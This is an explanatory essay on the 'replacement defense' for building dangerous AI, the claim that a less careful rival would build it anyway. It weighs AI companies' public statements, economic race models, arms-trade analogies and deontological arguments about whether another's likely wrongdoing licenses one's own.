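# The replacement defense: does the prospect of a less careful rival justify building dangerous AI?

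## What the defense claims and who relies on it

The replacement defense is an argument that some developers of artificial intelligence give for building a technology they regard as dangerous. They believe that advanced AI could kill everyone or take control of the future out of human hands. They build it anyway because they expect that a less careful company or a rival state would otherwise lead, and they think staying out would not make people safer. Arms exporters and scientists in weapons laboratories made the same argument long before anyone worried about AI, usually as "if I don't, someone else will". With AI, everyone alive is at risk, and the chief executives of two of the leading companies are among those who make the argument.

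The systems they worry about are more capable than today's chatbots and coding agents. In a court filing, OpenAI (2025), the maker of ChatGPT, described artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as AI that is generally smarter than humans and can outperform them at most economically valuable work. Superintelligence usually means AI that far surpasses people at nearly everything. Developers might lose control of such a system, or somebody might use it to build weapons or seize power.

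### The argument in numbered steps

Set out in full, the defense has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Advanced AI carries a serious risk of killing or disempowering everyone, and a developer would ordinarily have no right to expose people to such a risk.
2. If this developer abstained, someone else (the replacement) would build the technology anyway.
3. The replacement would be no more careful, and probably less careful, so people would be no safer if this developer abstained.
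4. A developer may do dangerous work that would ordinarily be wrong if people would be no safer were it to abstain.
5. Therefore this developer may build advanced AI.

Anyone who offers the replacement defense concedes that the work is dangerous enough to need defending. The claims that a replacement exists and would be less careful are about how other companies and governments behave, so evidence can count for or against them. The claim that this gives a developer the right to build the technology is a moral one, and someone could accept the first two claims and still reject it. People who use the everyday slogan usually state only that a replacement exists and leave their listeners to infer the rest.

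Suppose, using invented figures, that the risk is zero if nobody builds the technology. If the careless replacement builds it, there is a 20 percent chance that everyone dies. If the careful developer builds it instead, the chance is 15 percent. The careful developer therefore lowers the risk by five percentage points, which means 400 million fewer expected deaths in a population of eight billion. But it also runs a 15 percent risk of killing everyone with its own system, or 1.2 billion expected deaths, and its defenders have to show that imposing this risk is permissible.

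### The developers' own statements

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, gave an early version of the argument before the company existed. On May 25, 2015, when he worked at the startup accelerator Y Combinator, he wrote to Elon Musk that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that he thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it seemed good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He asked whether Y Combinator should start a "Manhattan Project for AI" and suggested that a nonprofit could hold the technology on the world's behalf. The text appears in *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, a newsletter post by Internal Tech Emails that draws on public records, and the index The Tech Emails Files lists the message under the 2026 case *Musk v. Altman*.

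Altman gave Musk no reason to think that Google would do it worse, but Musk had reasons of his own. Testifying in his lawsuit against OpenAI in April 2026, he told the jury that AI "could kill us all" and traced OpenAI's founding to an insert from Google's co-founder Larry Page, who he said had once called him a "specieist", meaning someone who unfairly favors his own species (Fortune, 2026). In a filing in the same case, OpenAI described a dinner in July 2015 at which Altman, Musk and others discussed whether a new lab could become and stay competitive with DeepMind, Google's AI company. The filing also quotes OpenAI's charter, in which the company declared that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to be effective at addressing AGI's impact. This differs slightly from Altman's argument because it holds that a developer who stays behind loses its say in how things go, as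 well as letting somebody else lead.

By 2017 Elon Musk's co-founders at OpenAI feared his control of AGI as well as that of Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. Musk wanted initial control of the for-profit company that the founders were planning. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, replied that the others shared Musk's fear of an "AGI dictatorship" under Hassabis, and that for the same reason they should not build a structure in which Musk could become a dictator. Musk left in 2018 and later started a competitor, xAI.

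Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has written the argument into its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risk from its models. The first version, from September 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI. But the company had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones, as an Anthropic insider pointed out in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

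Anthropic rewrote the policy on February 24, 2026, and gave several reasons in its announcement (Anthropic, 2026). Tests of dangerous capabilities had been more ambiguous than it had hoped, so it often could not show whether a model was safe or dangerous. Governments had moved slowly and turned their attention to competitiveness. One company might also be unable to put some of the strongest safeguards in place alone. Anthropic's example was security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers, which the research organization RAND had judged "currently not possible".

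Anthropic makes the most relevant argument in the introduction to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8. Its older policy aimed to bring the risk from its own models down to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. Anthropic now thinks that what matters for society is the combined risk from all developers. It argues that if one developer paused to put safety measures in place while others carried on without strong ones, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Responsible developers would lose their ability to do safety research, and the world could end up less safe. Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for.

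In the same document, Anthropic calls this reasoning "marginal risk analysis", which it defines as arguing that the risks from its own systems are relatively lower given the risks that other AI systems unavoidably pose. Under the company's rules, when such an argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the chief executive cannot approve the risk report without the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees. The company must also describe how its safeguards compare with competitors' and what it has done to encourage regulation. It has promised to admit when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if its own contribution to the total is small.

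In an appendix, Anthropic commits to delay development and deployment as needed if it has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to develop one. The delay would last until Anthropic can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The commitment therefore applies only when the second premise is false.

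Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has made the argument at greater length, applying it to rival states as well as rival companies. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (January 2026) wrote that the idea of stopping the technology is untenable because the method for building powerful AI is simple and the rewards are enormous. If one firm held back, he argued, its competitors would build the technology "nearly as fast". Even if every company in the democracies stopped or slowed down, by agreement or by law, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going", and he could see no way to make them stop. He acknowledged a "genuine tension" between taking time to build AI systems carefully and the need for democracies to stay ahead. He proposed denying autocracies the chips they need, so that democracies would have a few years to build more carefully.

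In the autumn, Amodei (2026) called on the industry to slow down in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, but he argued again that not building the technology would either deprive humanity of its benefits or place AI "in the hands of authoritarian powers". In November, Amodei (2026) explained in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that he had helped found Anthropic because he thought a company that built AI carefully could make the overall risk lower than it would be without that company. He still considered a halt "both infeasible and undesirable". The second essay also announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco (2026) reported on November 30 in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. A developer can therefore hold back some of its work and still rely on the replacement defense for the rest.

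### How much rests on it

In his November essay, Amodei gave three reasons against stopping: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the technology has great benefits, and it can be built safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely. For him, the replacement argument is one consideration among several. A reader who rejected it could still think the work worthwhile if the benefits were large and the danger small enough.

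Joe Carlsmith is a philosopher who spent about seven years at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization, much of it working on the risks of advanced AI. In November 2025 he announced that he was moving to Anthropic to help design Claude's character. Speaking only for himself, he said there was a double-digit percent chance that the kind of technology Anthropic is building would destroy humanity's whole future. He thought that no developer, including Anthropic, had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and that the medical and economic benefits, though serious, do not currently justify the risk. He concluded that the only viable justifications for trying to build superintelligence appeal to the possibility that someone else will build it anyway.

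That is a large concession from someone about to join the company. It rules out two of the three reasons Amodei would later give, at least for superintelligence and given current knowledge. If Carlsmith is right about the danger and the benefits, the replacement defense is the only one available to a developer of superintelligence.

Carlsmith thought that a wiser and better coordinated world would allow no company to attempt superintelligence with present knowledge, and he supported global restraint of the right kind. But he did not conclude that Anthropic should shut down on its own. He found the question of how to act without such restraint complicated, and his best guess was that Anthropic does more good than harm. He also warned that people can misuse the argument. Someone who mainly wants to be part of the action, and says that others will build superintelligence anyway, has not given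 the kind of justification he meant.

### No difference and mitigation

A developer who says that people would be no safer if it abstained may mean either that abstaining would leave the victims no better off (the no-difference version of the defense) or that its taking part leaves people safer than they would be if the replacement acted (the mitigation version).

The British philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the no-difference version in a 1975 paper, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. In one of his cases, a scientist takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. He need not think the research is good. He argues that turning the job down would not stop it, because somebody else would fill the post. If the other applicant is just as able, the same weapons are developed on much the same schedule and threaten the same people. In the figures above, the risk would be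 20 percent whoever did the work. The scientist can therefore claim only that his taking the job leaves nobody worse off, not that it helps anybody.

A small change to the case produces the mitigation version. Bernard Williams, another British philosopher, had described it in 1973. George, a chemist who opposes such weapons, hears that if he refuses a post in a weapons laboratory, it will go to a man who would pursue the research with more zeal. Unlike Glover's scientist, George can say that the work will go more slowly if he takes the post, and that fewer people may die of it. His case matches the one in which the risk falls from 20 percent to 15.

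Both versions are familiar from the arms trade, whose ethics the political theorist James Christensen has studied, including sales to repressive governments. A minister who approves such a sale may use the no-difference version and say that another country would supply the same rifles next month. Or she may use the mitigation version and say that her country attaches conditions, trains the buyer's soldiers in the laws of war and can cut off spare parts if they start shooting protesters, while the other supplier would do none of this. She has to know much more about the other supplier to make the mitigation claim.

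The arms trade adds a complication that the weapons scientist's case lacks. George keeps the zealous man out by taking the laboratory's only vacancy, but a government that wants rifles can buy from two countries at once. If the developer joins its rival in the field instead of replacing it, this is partial substitution, and the comparison between 20 percent and 15 percent no longer applies. The relevant figure is then the risk with both at work, which could be lower or higher than 20 percent.

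Most of the developers' statements belong to the mitigation version. Altman thought it would be good for someone other than Google to be first, and Anthropic warned that a pause by one developer could make the world less safe. Amodei's remark that other companies would build the technology "nearly as fast" comes closer to the no-difference version, since it concerns only whether the technology gets built. His fear of authoritarian states belongs to the mitigation version. In November Amodei explained how he expects Anthropic to lower the risk without taking a rival's place. He expects other companies to adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes and to copy practices that help it win recruits and customers. He denied that this means rushing to build safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. He also acknowledged that a company at the front, where its example has the most influence,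 accelerates the whole field. This account assumes several developers, so it is a case of partial substitution.

### An employee, a company and a state

The meaning of "someone else will do it" depends on who says it. For an engineer at an AI company, "someone else" is the next applicant for her job. If she turns the job down, the company carries on, perhaps with a slightly weaker team, and the chance of catastrophe hardly changes. Her own work may also differ in kind from the company's work as a whole. Carlsmith relied on this difference when he explained his move to Anthropic. He thought it could be both good and permissible for some people to do safety work inside an organization that did more harm than good overall, so his decision did not depend entirely on his favorable view of Anthropic. Other employees of AI companies have drawn a different conclusion and resigned.

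If an AI company quit, its replacements would be rival companies. Its departure would change more than an engineer's would, because its researchers, customers and investors would have to go elsewhere. Carlsmith noted that anyone who imagines the industry without Anthropic should also imagine what its current staff would be doing instead. Some might work for a competitor, and others might campaign for tighter regulation.

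A government can bind every company on its territory by law, so it has less use for the argument that another domestic firm would step in. The rival it expects to build the AI instead is a foreign state, which it cannot command. It also has tools that no company has, such as treaties and export controls on chips.

People who use this defense often switch between these levels without saying so. When Amodei wrote that authoritarian countries would keep going, he was describing what would happen if all companies in democratic countries stopped. A government considering a ban can use that claim directly. A single company considering whether to stop would still have competitors in democratic countries, so it needs his other claim, that other companies would build the technology nearly as fast, and some reason to think those companies would be less careful.

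### The moral terms

Someone who judges actions only by their results can accept the defense with little philosophical argument. If the risk really is 15 percent with the careful developer and 20 percent with the replacement, and there is no better option, the careful developer should build. People who believe in constraints will find the defense harder to accept. A constraint morally forbids doing certain things to people, even when doing them would produce a somewhat better result. For example, it is wrong to take your neighbor's car without asking just because you have more use for it this afternoon.

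Such a bar plausibly applies to exposing people to a grave risk of death without their consent, and the developer in the example exposes eight billion people. The word "somewhat" leaves room for argument, because many philosophers who accept constraints think that enough good can override them. For example, you may take the car to get a bleeding child to hospital. These philosophers disagree about how much good is enough.

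A justification shows that an act was permissible, as when a passer-by smashes a car window to free a child from the heat. An excuse grants that the act was wrong but reduces the blame. A teenager who smashes a car window because an older boy threatened to beat him has at most an excuse. AI developers who rely on the replacement defense want a justification, but an executive who said that investors would have removed her if she had slowed down would be offering an excuse.

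The remaining distinction concerns what the agent knew. An act is permissible in the fact-relative sense if it is permissible given the facts, and in the evidence-relative sense if it is permissible given what the agent had reason to believe. For example, a host carefully reads a cake's label and serves the cake to a guest with a nut allergy, who falls ill because the cake contained nuts that the factory had not listed. Serving the cake was permissible in the evidence-relative sense but not in the fact-relative sense.

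A developer cannot observe what would have happened if it had abstained. It may have had good grounds for the figures of 20 and 15 percent even though the rival was about to run out of money, or governments were about to step in, and nobody else would have built the technology. In that case, the developer created the whole 15 percent risk itself, with no reduction in risk to offset it. If the rest of the argument is sound, building the technology was permissible given the developer's evidence but impermissible given the facts.

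## Checking whether someone worse would build it anyway

The second and third premises of the replacement defense are that someone else would build the technology and would be no more careful. Whether they are true, and whether taking part would help, depends on whether anyone else would build it, how soon, how much less carefully, and whether this developer's entry would push the rival out or only add a competitor. A developer can be right that someone else would build it and still leave people less safe because it was wrong about the timing, the rival's carelessness, or the effect of its own entry.

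### A worked example

The earlier comparison of a 20 percent risk from the replacement with a 15 percent risk from the careful developer assumed that the replacement would certainly build the technology and that it would drop out if the careful developer stepped in. The following figures are also invented, but they don't rely on either assumption. They make the rival more dangerous, which helps the defense a little.

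Suppose that if the careful developer abstains, there is a 90 percent chance that a rival builds the technology, and a 30 percent chance of catastrophe if it does. If nobody builds it, there is no risk. The total risk if the careful developer abstains is then 0.9 × 0.3, or 27 percent.

Now suppose the careful developer joins, so somebody is certain to finish. Half the time the careful developer finishes first, with a 15 percent risk, which contributes 0.5 × 15, or 7.5 percentage points. The other half of the time the rival finishes first. The race has made the rival hastier and raised its risk to 35 percent, which contributes 0.5 × 35, or 17.5 points. The total risk is 25 percent.

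Joining therefore lowers the risk by two percentage points, which means 160 million fewer expected deaths. If the developer had pushed the rival out altogether, the risk would have fallen by twelve points, to 15 percent. Most of that reduction is lost because the rival is still competing and is in more of a hurry.

The table changes one assumption at a time.

| What changes | Risk if the developer abstains | Risk if it joins |
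|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the starting figures) | 27% | 25% |
| The race makes the rival hastier still, with a 40% risk | 27% | 27.5% |
| A lone rival builds with a probability of 0.8 | 24% | 25% |
| The careful developer finishes first only 35% of the time | 27% | 28% |
| Abstaining delays the technology, and better safety research cuts a lone rival's risk to 27% | 24.3% | 25% |
| The rival copies the careful developer's methods, and its risk in the race falls to 25% | 27% | 20% |

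Four of the five changes, all small, make abstaining safer. Joining loses its advantage once the rival's risk in the race reaches 39 percent, or once the careful developer's chance of finishing first falls to 40 percent. The last row shows what defenders hope for, and it matches Amodei's account, in which Anthropic lowers the risk because other companies adopt its safety techniques.

Published estimates of the danger differ by far more than a few points. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, cites surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent, a forecasting group's figure of 25 percent for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and a figure of 75 percent for development at full speed. A defender can fairly reply that the argument still holds if the overall level of risk is wrong. If every risk in the example were half as large, joining would still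 be safer, with a risk of 12.5 percent instead of 13.5 percent. But the argument does depend on how the two developers' risks compare and on how the rival would react, and none of those estimates covers either question.

### Models of the race

The extra five points of risk from the rival's haste are a guess. Several economists and philosophers have tried to work out what causes such haste and how it changes with the number of competitors.

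*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, c, between 0 and a maximum, µ. It then chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s finishes first. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

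A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e to the team, so the expected gain is εse/µ. But the team had a 1 in n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by ε, so the expected loss is ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, at s = µ/(en). This leaves a disaster risk of 1 − µ/(en), or no risk if µ is at least en.

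With µ and e both set to 1, the formula gives a risk of 50 percent for two teams and 80 percent for five. Halving the enmity reduces the risk for five teams to 60 percent.

Extra teams also increase the danger when every team's capability is public. The exception is when each team knows its own capability but not the others'. Only the weaker teams then take risks, and they are less likely to win when there are more teams, so extra teams make the race safer if capability matters enough compared with risk-taking. With µ at 4 and e at 0.5, for example, the risk is 4.7 percent for two teams and 4.0 percent for five.

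A defender could fairly object that this model gives all teams the same motives, whereas the careful developer claims to be different. But anyone who joins a race because they dread a rival's victory has high enmity by definition, and in the model high enmity leads teams to cut their own precautions. The careful developer's 15 percent may therefore be too low once it is racing.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reached a related result by comparing the payoffs of going first and going second. V is the value of the prize, I the cost of the investment, D the harm a catastrophe would do to each player, and π the probability that the AI is safe. The player who goes first expects πV − (1 − π)D − I. The other player gets none of the prize but suffers the same catastrophe, so expects −(1 − π)D. The advantage of going first is the difference between these payoffs,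 πV − I. D cancels out, so increasing it does not deter anyone from going first.

Tan then supposed that a player believes its own AI would be safer than its rival's. The advantage of going first becomes:

π(self)V − I + D(π(self) − π(rival))

Tan calls the last term the "saviour premium". If the player puts its own risk at 15 percent and its rival's at 30, the premium is 15 percent of D. So the belief behind the replacement defense, that a rival would be less careful, gives a developer an extra reason to hurry, and that reason gets stronger as the potential catastrophe gets worse. The belief has this effect even if it is false, and both players can hold it about each other.

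However, Tan treats the rival's acceleration as a given, which is close to assuming the defense's second premise. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead models two profit-seeking firms that can watch each other and change speed at any moment. In the model, safety knowledge grows at a steady rate, and danger arises only when the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of it. A disaster ends both firms' profits.

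If the danger is low, both firms race. If it is high and both are racing at full speed, at least one would do better by slowing down, and the firms can hold each other to a safer pace. At intermediate levels either outcome is possible, and much depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their progress, because a firm that speeds up can build a bigger lead before its rival notices.

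On this account, whether a rival would build the technology anyway depends partly on how dangerous it is and partly on what this developer does. The model's weak point is its assumption that both firms know how large the danger is. A real rival that thinks the danger is exaggerated might race even where the rival in the model would hold back.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. As the number of firms grows, the industry shifts resources toward speed and the risk of catastrophe rises. Above a certain number, firms keep racing even though they expect achieving AGI to leave them worse off. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explained this with a selfish version of the replacement defense: a catastrophe would affect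 a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

The three economists also found some support for a careful entrant. If one company can convincingly commit to spending more on safety and moving more slowly, its competitors should slow down too. A company that promises to be careful and also to stay at the front has not made that commitment. The economists found that a government project designed to put safety ahead of speed could also improve matters in some circumstances.

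Gan's November 2026 model has three identical labs, each deciding how much of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. A lab that speeds up gets the whole benefit of arriving earlier but bears only part of the added danger. With Gan's illustrative figures, the risk of catastrophe is 53 percent with two labs, 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four or five. If a common rule limited the speed of all three labs, the risk would be 6 percent.

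Gan also calculated what happens if one of the three slows almost to a stop. The other two cut the share of computing power they spend on capability research from 50 percent to 35, and the risk falls from 75 percent to 57. That reduction is much smaller than under a common rule, which lowers the risk to 6 percent, but it is still substantial.

Most of that improvement, though, comes from Gan's assumption that each lab contributes a third of the danger when all three go at the same speed, so removing one lab removes its third. By the same formula, the risk would have dropped to about 61 percent even if the other two had not slowed. Whether rivals slow down depends on the size of the commercial prize, and with a smaller prize they may respond to a modest slowdown by speeding up. In the model, all the labs also spend the same share of computing power on safety, so it cannot show what happens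 if the lab that holds back is the most careful of the three, which is the case that matters for the defense.

There is a little experimental evidence in addition to the mathematical models. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested whether people choosing between safe and unsafe development in a simplified race respond mainly to the level of risk, their own taste for risk or their position in the race. As the title indicates, position mattered most, and falling behind led participants to choose unsafe development. If companies behave the same way, a careful developer that takes the lead makes its rivals more likely to cut corners. That would be a reason to expect the hastier rival in the table, though companies, unlike participants in an experiment, have to answer to directors, lawyers and customers.

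### How far behind the others are

Many organizations already build advanced AI. According to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the industry's supply chain, the research group Epoch AI's sample includes 164 frontier models released in 2025, 79 by Chinese organizations and 68 by American ones. If one developer had abstained, another would almost certainly have built systems like today's. The number of developers is weaker evidence that someone else would build superintelligence, which may require far more computing power than most of them have.

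Comparing the leading models with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, is one way to judge how soon a replacement would arrive. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the leaders by an average of four months on an index that combines many tests. That is roughly the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page put the gap in hacking ability at six to seven months. The UK's AI Security Institute had found a gap of four to seven months for hacking, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

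The gap may be wider than that. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, puts it at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. The private tests are probably the better guide, since a developer can train its models on a public test, deliberately or not.

A lag of four to ten months fits Amodei's claim that competitors would build the technology "nearly as fast". But the lag measures how quickly other developers follow a leader, not how quickly they would have built the technology without one. OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a similar model, R1, the following January. Other developers had already been experimenting with the same idea, but critics of the leading labs argue that only OpenAI's demonstration persuaded everyone to spend heavily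 on it. If the critics are right, a leader that holds back might delay the field by much more than the measured lag.

Advances by one leading lab also put pressure on the others. In December 2025, after Google's Gemini model overtook ChatGPT on important tests, Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI and moved resources away from planned products to respond. Amodei has conceded that a company at the front accelerates the whole field. These facts don't measure the effect, but they make it unlikely that a new frontier competitor leaves its rivals' speed unchanged.

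China's position looks different if one counts hardware instead of models. On its *Huawei Horinger* page, updated on November 6, 2026, Epoch AI estimates that a data center Huawei runs in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips and will have that of 141,000 by early 2028. The site uses Huawei's own Ascend chips, so its growth depends on how many Huawei can make.

Huawei is unlikely to catch up with Nvidia soon because it is short of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need to move data quickly. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's. These figures cover one site and one manufacturer, not all the computing power that Chinese developers can use. Still, they suggest that if superintelligence took enormous amounts of computing power and American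 companies had stopped, China would need a good deal longer than a few months to reach it first.

Whether someone worse would build dangerous AI anyway, and how soon, depends on who abstains. If a single American company abstained, its competitors would have comparable systems within months. If the American government stopped all of its companies, the replacement would probably be Chinese and might be years away, which would leave more time for safety research.

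The value of such a delay is uncertain. In Gan's model, a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later stage to 36 percent of what it would have been. But nobody has measured that rate, and Gan set it to match a judgment by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, about how much good strict safety reviews would do.

There is less evidence about how careful rival developers are than about how fast they are. An open-weight model is less safe in at least one respect, because users can remove its guardrails and the developer cannot take it back. The leading American companies are harder to tell apart. On September 29, 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to the same internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary and carries no penalties, so some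 signatories may do much less than others. But because they have all made the same promises, a developer that justifies its work by its rivals' carelessness has to show that those rivals are careless in practice.

### The burden of proof

Arms exporters face the same four questions. Christensen's *The Morality of Substitution Intervention* works through them for British arms sales to Saudi Arabia during the civil war in Yemen. Saudi Arabia led a coalition that caused most of the civilian casualties and whose airstrikes hit homes, markets, schools and hospitals. British ministers answered critics by saying that the sales gave Britain influence. British personnel worked alongside the Saudi military and could urge it to obey the laws of war. Jeremy Hunt, a former foreign secretary, wrote that halting exports would make Britain "irrelevant to the course of events in Yemen".

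Everyone in this debate compared the sales with what would have happened without them, but they imagined different alternatives. Some opponents assumed that the Saudis could not have fought so brutally without British weapons, while some supporters assumed that the Saudis would have fought on with nobody to restrain them. Christensen thought another country would most likely have supplied the weapons and gained the influence that came with them. If so, Britain needed to show that it restrained the Saudis more than that country would have.

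Christensen accepts that arguments of this kind can succeed. In one of his cases, a terrorist is running toward the center of a crowded market. Anne and Ben can each throw a gun to Chris, who will shoot at the terrorist and probably hit bystanders. Anne's gun is more accurate. She has good reason to think Ben will throw his if she does not throw hers, and keep it if she does. Christensen finds it plausible that Anne may throw her gun. She knows who the replacement is, how much worse his gun is, and that throwing hers will keep his from being used. British ministers knew none of this about the backup supplier with much confidence.

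Christensen argues that ministers don't deserve the benefit of the doubt when nobody can be sure who would replace Britain as the supplier. Arming a government that is bombing civilians is wrong unless something justifies it, so the seller must provide the justification. The seller might also be making things worse by keeping out a better supplier.

If Britain knows that France would replace it and impose hardly any restrictions, Britain improves matters by being slightly stricter than France. But if the replacement might be Australia, which might impose moderately strict conditions, being slightly stricter than France is not enough. Christensen allows that demanding proof that Britain has not made things worse may be unreasonable, but Britain must at least show that it has not taken too large a risk of making them worse.

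The AI example shows how a favorable average can hide such a risk. The lone rival's 30 percent risk of catastrophe might be an average of two possibilities. There might be a 60 percent chance that the rival is reckless and its risk is 40 percent, and a 40 percent chance that it is as careful as this developer and its risk is 15 percent. Suppose the race adds five points in either case. If the rival is reckless, joining lowers the total risk from 36 percent to 30. If it is careful, joining raises the total from 13.5 percent to 17.5. Joining still lowers the risk by two points on average, but there is a 40 percent chance that the developer has put everyone in more danger.

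Someone who cares only about expected deaths will say that only the two points matter. Christensen's demand for more makes sense only if exposing people to the danger is wrong without a justification, as people who believe in constraints think it is. On their view, a developer should not count its ignorance about its rival in its own favor.

Even a seller that knows who would replace it has to count the harm it adds by taking part. Christensen identifies several ways Britain may have added harm. It may have sold its weapons more cheaply than its rivals, so the Saudis could buy more. It gave up the chance to join Germany and Denmark, which had stopped selling, in pressing other countries to stop too. It probably broke the Arms Trade Treaty, which it had ratified, and so weakened rules that were still new. And it showed the Saudi government that it could behave brutally and still do business.

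The last of these harms, Britain's encouragement of the Saudis, added to other sellers' encouragement instead of simply replacing it. This was a case of partial substitution, because the backup supplier was almost certainly a country already selling to the Saudis. Britain took over some of that country's sales, but the Saudis received encouragement from both. Christensen adds that merely offering weapons sends the same message, so even a country that wins every contract adds its encouragement to that of the rivals who made offers.

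Christensen concludes that Britain's influence had to do more good than the backup supplier would have done and also make up for the harm Britain added. He calls this the "sufficient good". Britain might have needed to do even more, because anyone who can save people from serious harm without unreasonable sacrifice ought to do so, and greater influence makes it possible to save more people. Since the Saudis went on fighting as viciously as before, he sees little sign that Britain did even the sufficient good. He does not claim to rule out every other defense of the sales, such as the Yemeni government's right to defend itself.

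Similar harms can follow when an AI company enters the field. It may lower prices, attract investors to the industry and make discoveries that its rivals copy. It may also find it harder to persuade others to hold back. Christensen argued in an earlier paper, *Weapons, Security, & Oppression*, that a country that sells to an oppressive regime loses any chance of persuading others not to. AI developers often claim the reverse, that only a leading company can influence the rules. Both could be partly true, since regulators may listen to a successful company while its competitors ignore its appeals for restraint.

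In the worked example, joining would lower the risk from 27 percent to 22.5 if it had no effect on the rival's haste. The rival's added haste cuts that 4.5-point reduction to two points. The starting figures leave out any influence the developer might have had by staying out. If its refusal would have made governments a little more willing to act, and lowered the chance of a lone rival building the technology from 90 percent to 83, joining would no longer reduce the risk.

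## Why another's likely wrong does not license one's own

Suppose the developer has checked and found that a rival would build the technology, would be less careful, and would drop out if this developer went ahead. Someone who believes in constraints can accept all of that and still ask why the rival's conduct should affect what this developer may do.

The developer and its rival are different agents, and each must answer for its own acts. If it is wrong to expose eight billion people to a grave risk of death, it is wrong for both of them. The rival's willingness to do it gives the developer a reason to try to stop the rival, but does not cancel the developer's own duty not to impose that risk.

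Moral theories that include constraints are called deontological. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007), deontologists typically think that each person should obey a constraint, not try to maximize obedience to it. On this view, you may not do the forbidden thing even to prevent other people from doing it more often. The blog post *The Cost of Constraints* (2021) begins with a standard example. Five people are each about to murder a different victim, and Protagonist can prevent all five murders only by killing a sixth person. One killing is a better result than five, but a deontologist would normally say that Protagonist must not do it. McNaughton and Rawling note in *Deontological ethics* (2011) that some deontologists would make an exception if breaking the constraint were the only way to avoid catastrophe.

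So "someone worse would do it" does not imply "I may do it" without a further moral premise. But Protagonist kills a person whom nobody was threatening, whereas the careful developer endangers the same people the rival would have endangered. Philosophers have invented several cases to test whether this difference matters.

### George, Jim and the jellybeans

Bernard Williams gave George, the chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons, strong reasons to take the laboratory job. In Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism for and against* (1973), George has a new doctorate, poor health and no work. His wife supports the family, and the strain is damaging their small children. The older chemist who offers to arrange the job wants to help the family but is also alarmed by the other candidate's zeal. A utilitarian, who judges acts by the total happiness they produce, would say that George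 should obviously accept, but Williams thought this answer was wrong.

Williams reasoned that each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves. Utilitarians hold George just as responsible for what he fails to prevent, so another man's enthusiasm for weapons can oblige George to work on them. Williams thought this attacked George's integrity, meaning the connection between his actions and his deepest convictions. George can't point to doomed victims, because the people the weapons might kill are hypothetical and in the future. He also has a good deal to gain, and Williams did not think his family's need for money settled the matter.

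Williams's argument supports George's refusal because taking the job would betray his convictions. An executive who has always wanted to build AI betrays no conviction by building it. The argument is therefore better at defending someone who refuses than at criticizing someone who accepts. The critic needs a reason based on the people whom the AI would put at risk.

In Williams's other case, the victims are present. Jim, on a botanical expedition, wanders into a South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty villagers as a warning to protesters. Because Jim is an honored guest, the captain offers him the privilege of shooting one of them himself. If Jim accepts, the others will go free, but if he refuses, a soldier called Pedro will shoot all twenty. The villagers beg him to accept. Williams thought the utilitarian was probably right that Jim should shoot, but denied that this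 was obvious.

Williams also pointed out that Jim's refusal would not make Pedro shoot. A captain who told Jim "you leave me with no alternative" would be lying. Similarly, if a careful developer abstains and its rival builds a system that kills everyone, the rival did the killing. The developer may still deserve criticism, but for failing to prevent the deaths rather than for killing anyone.

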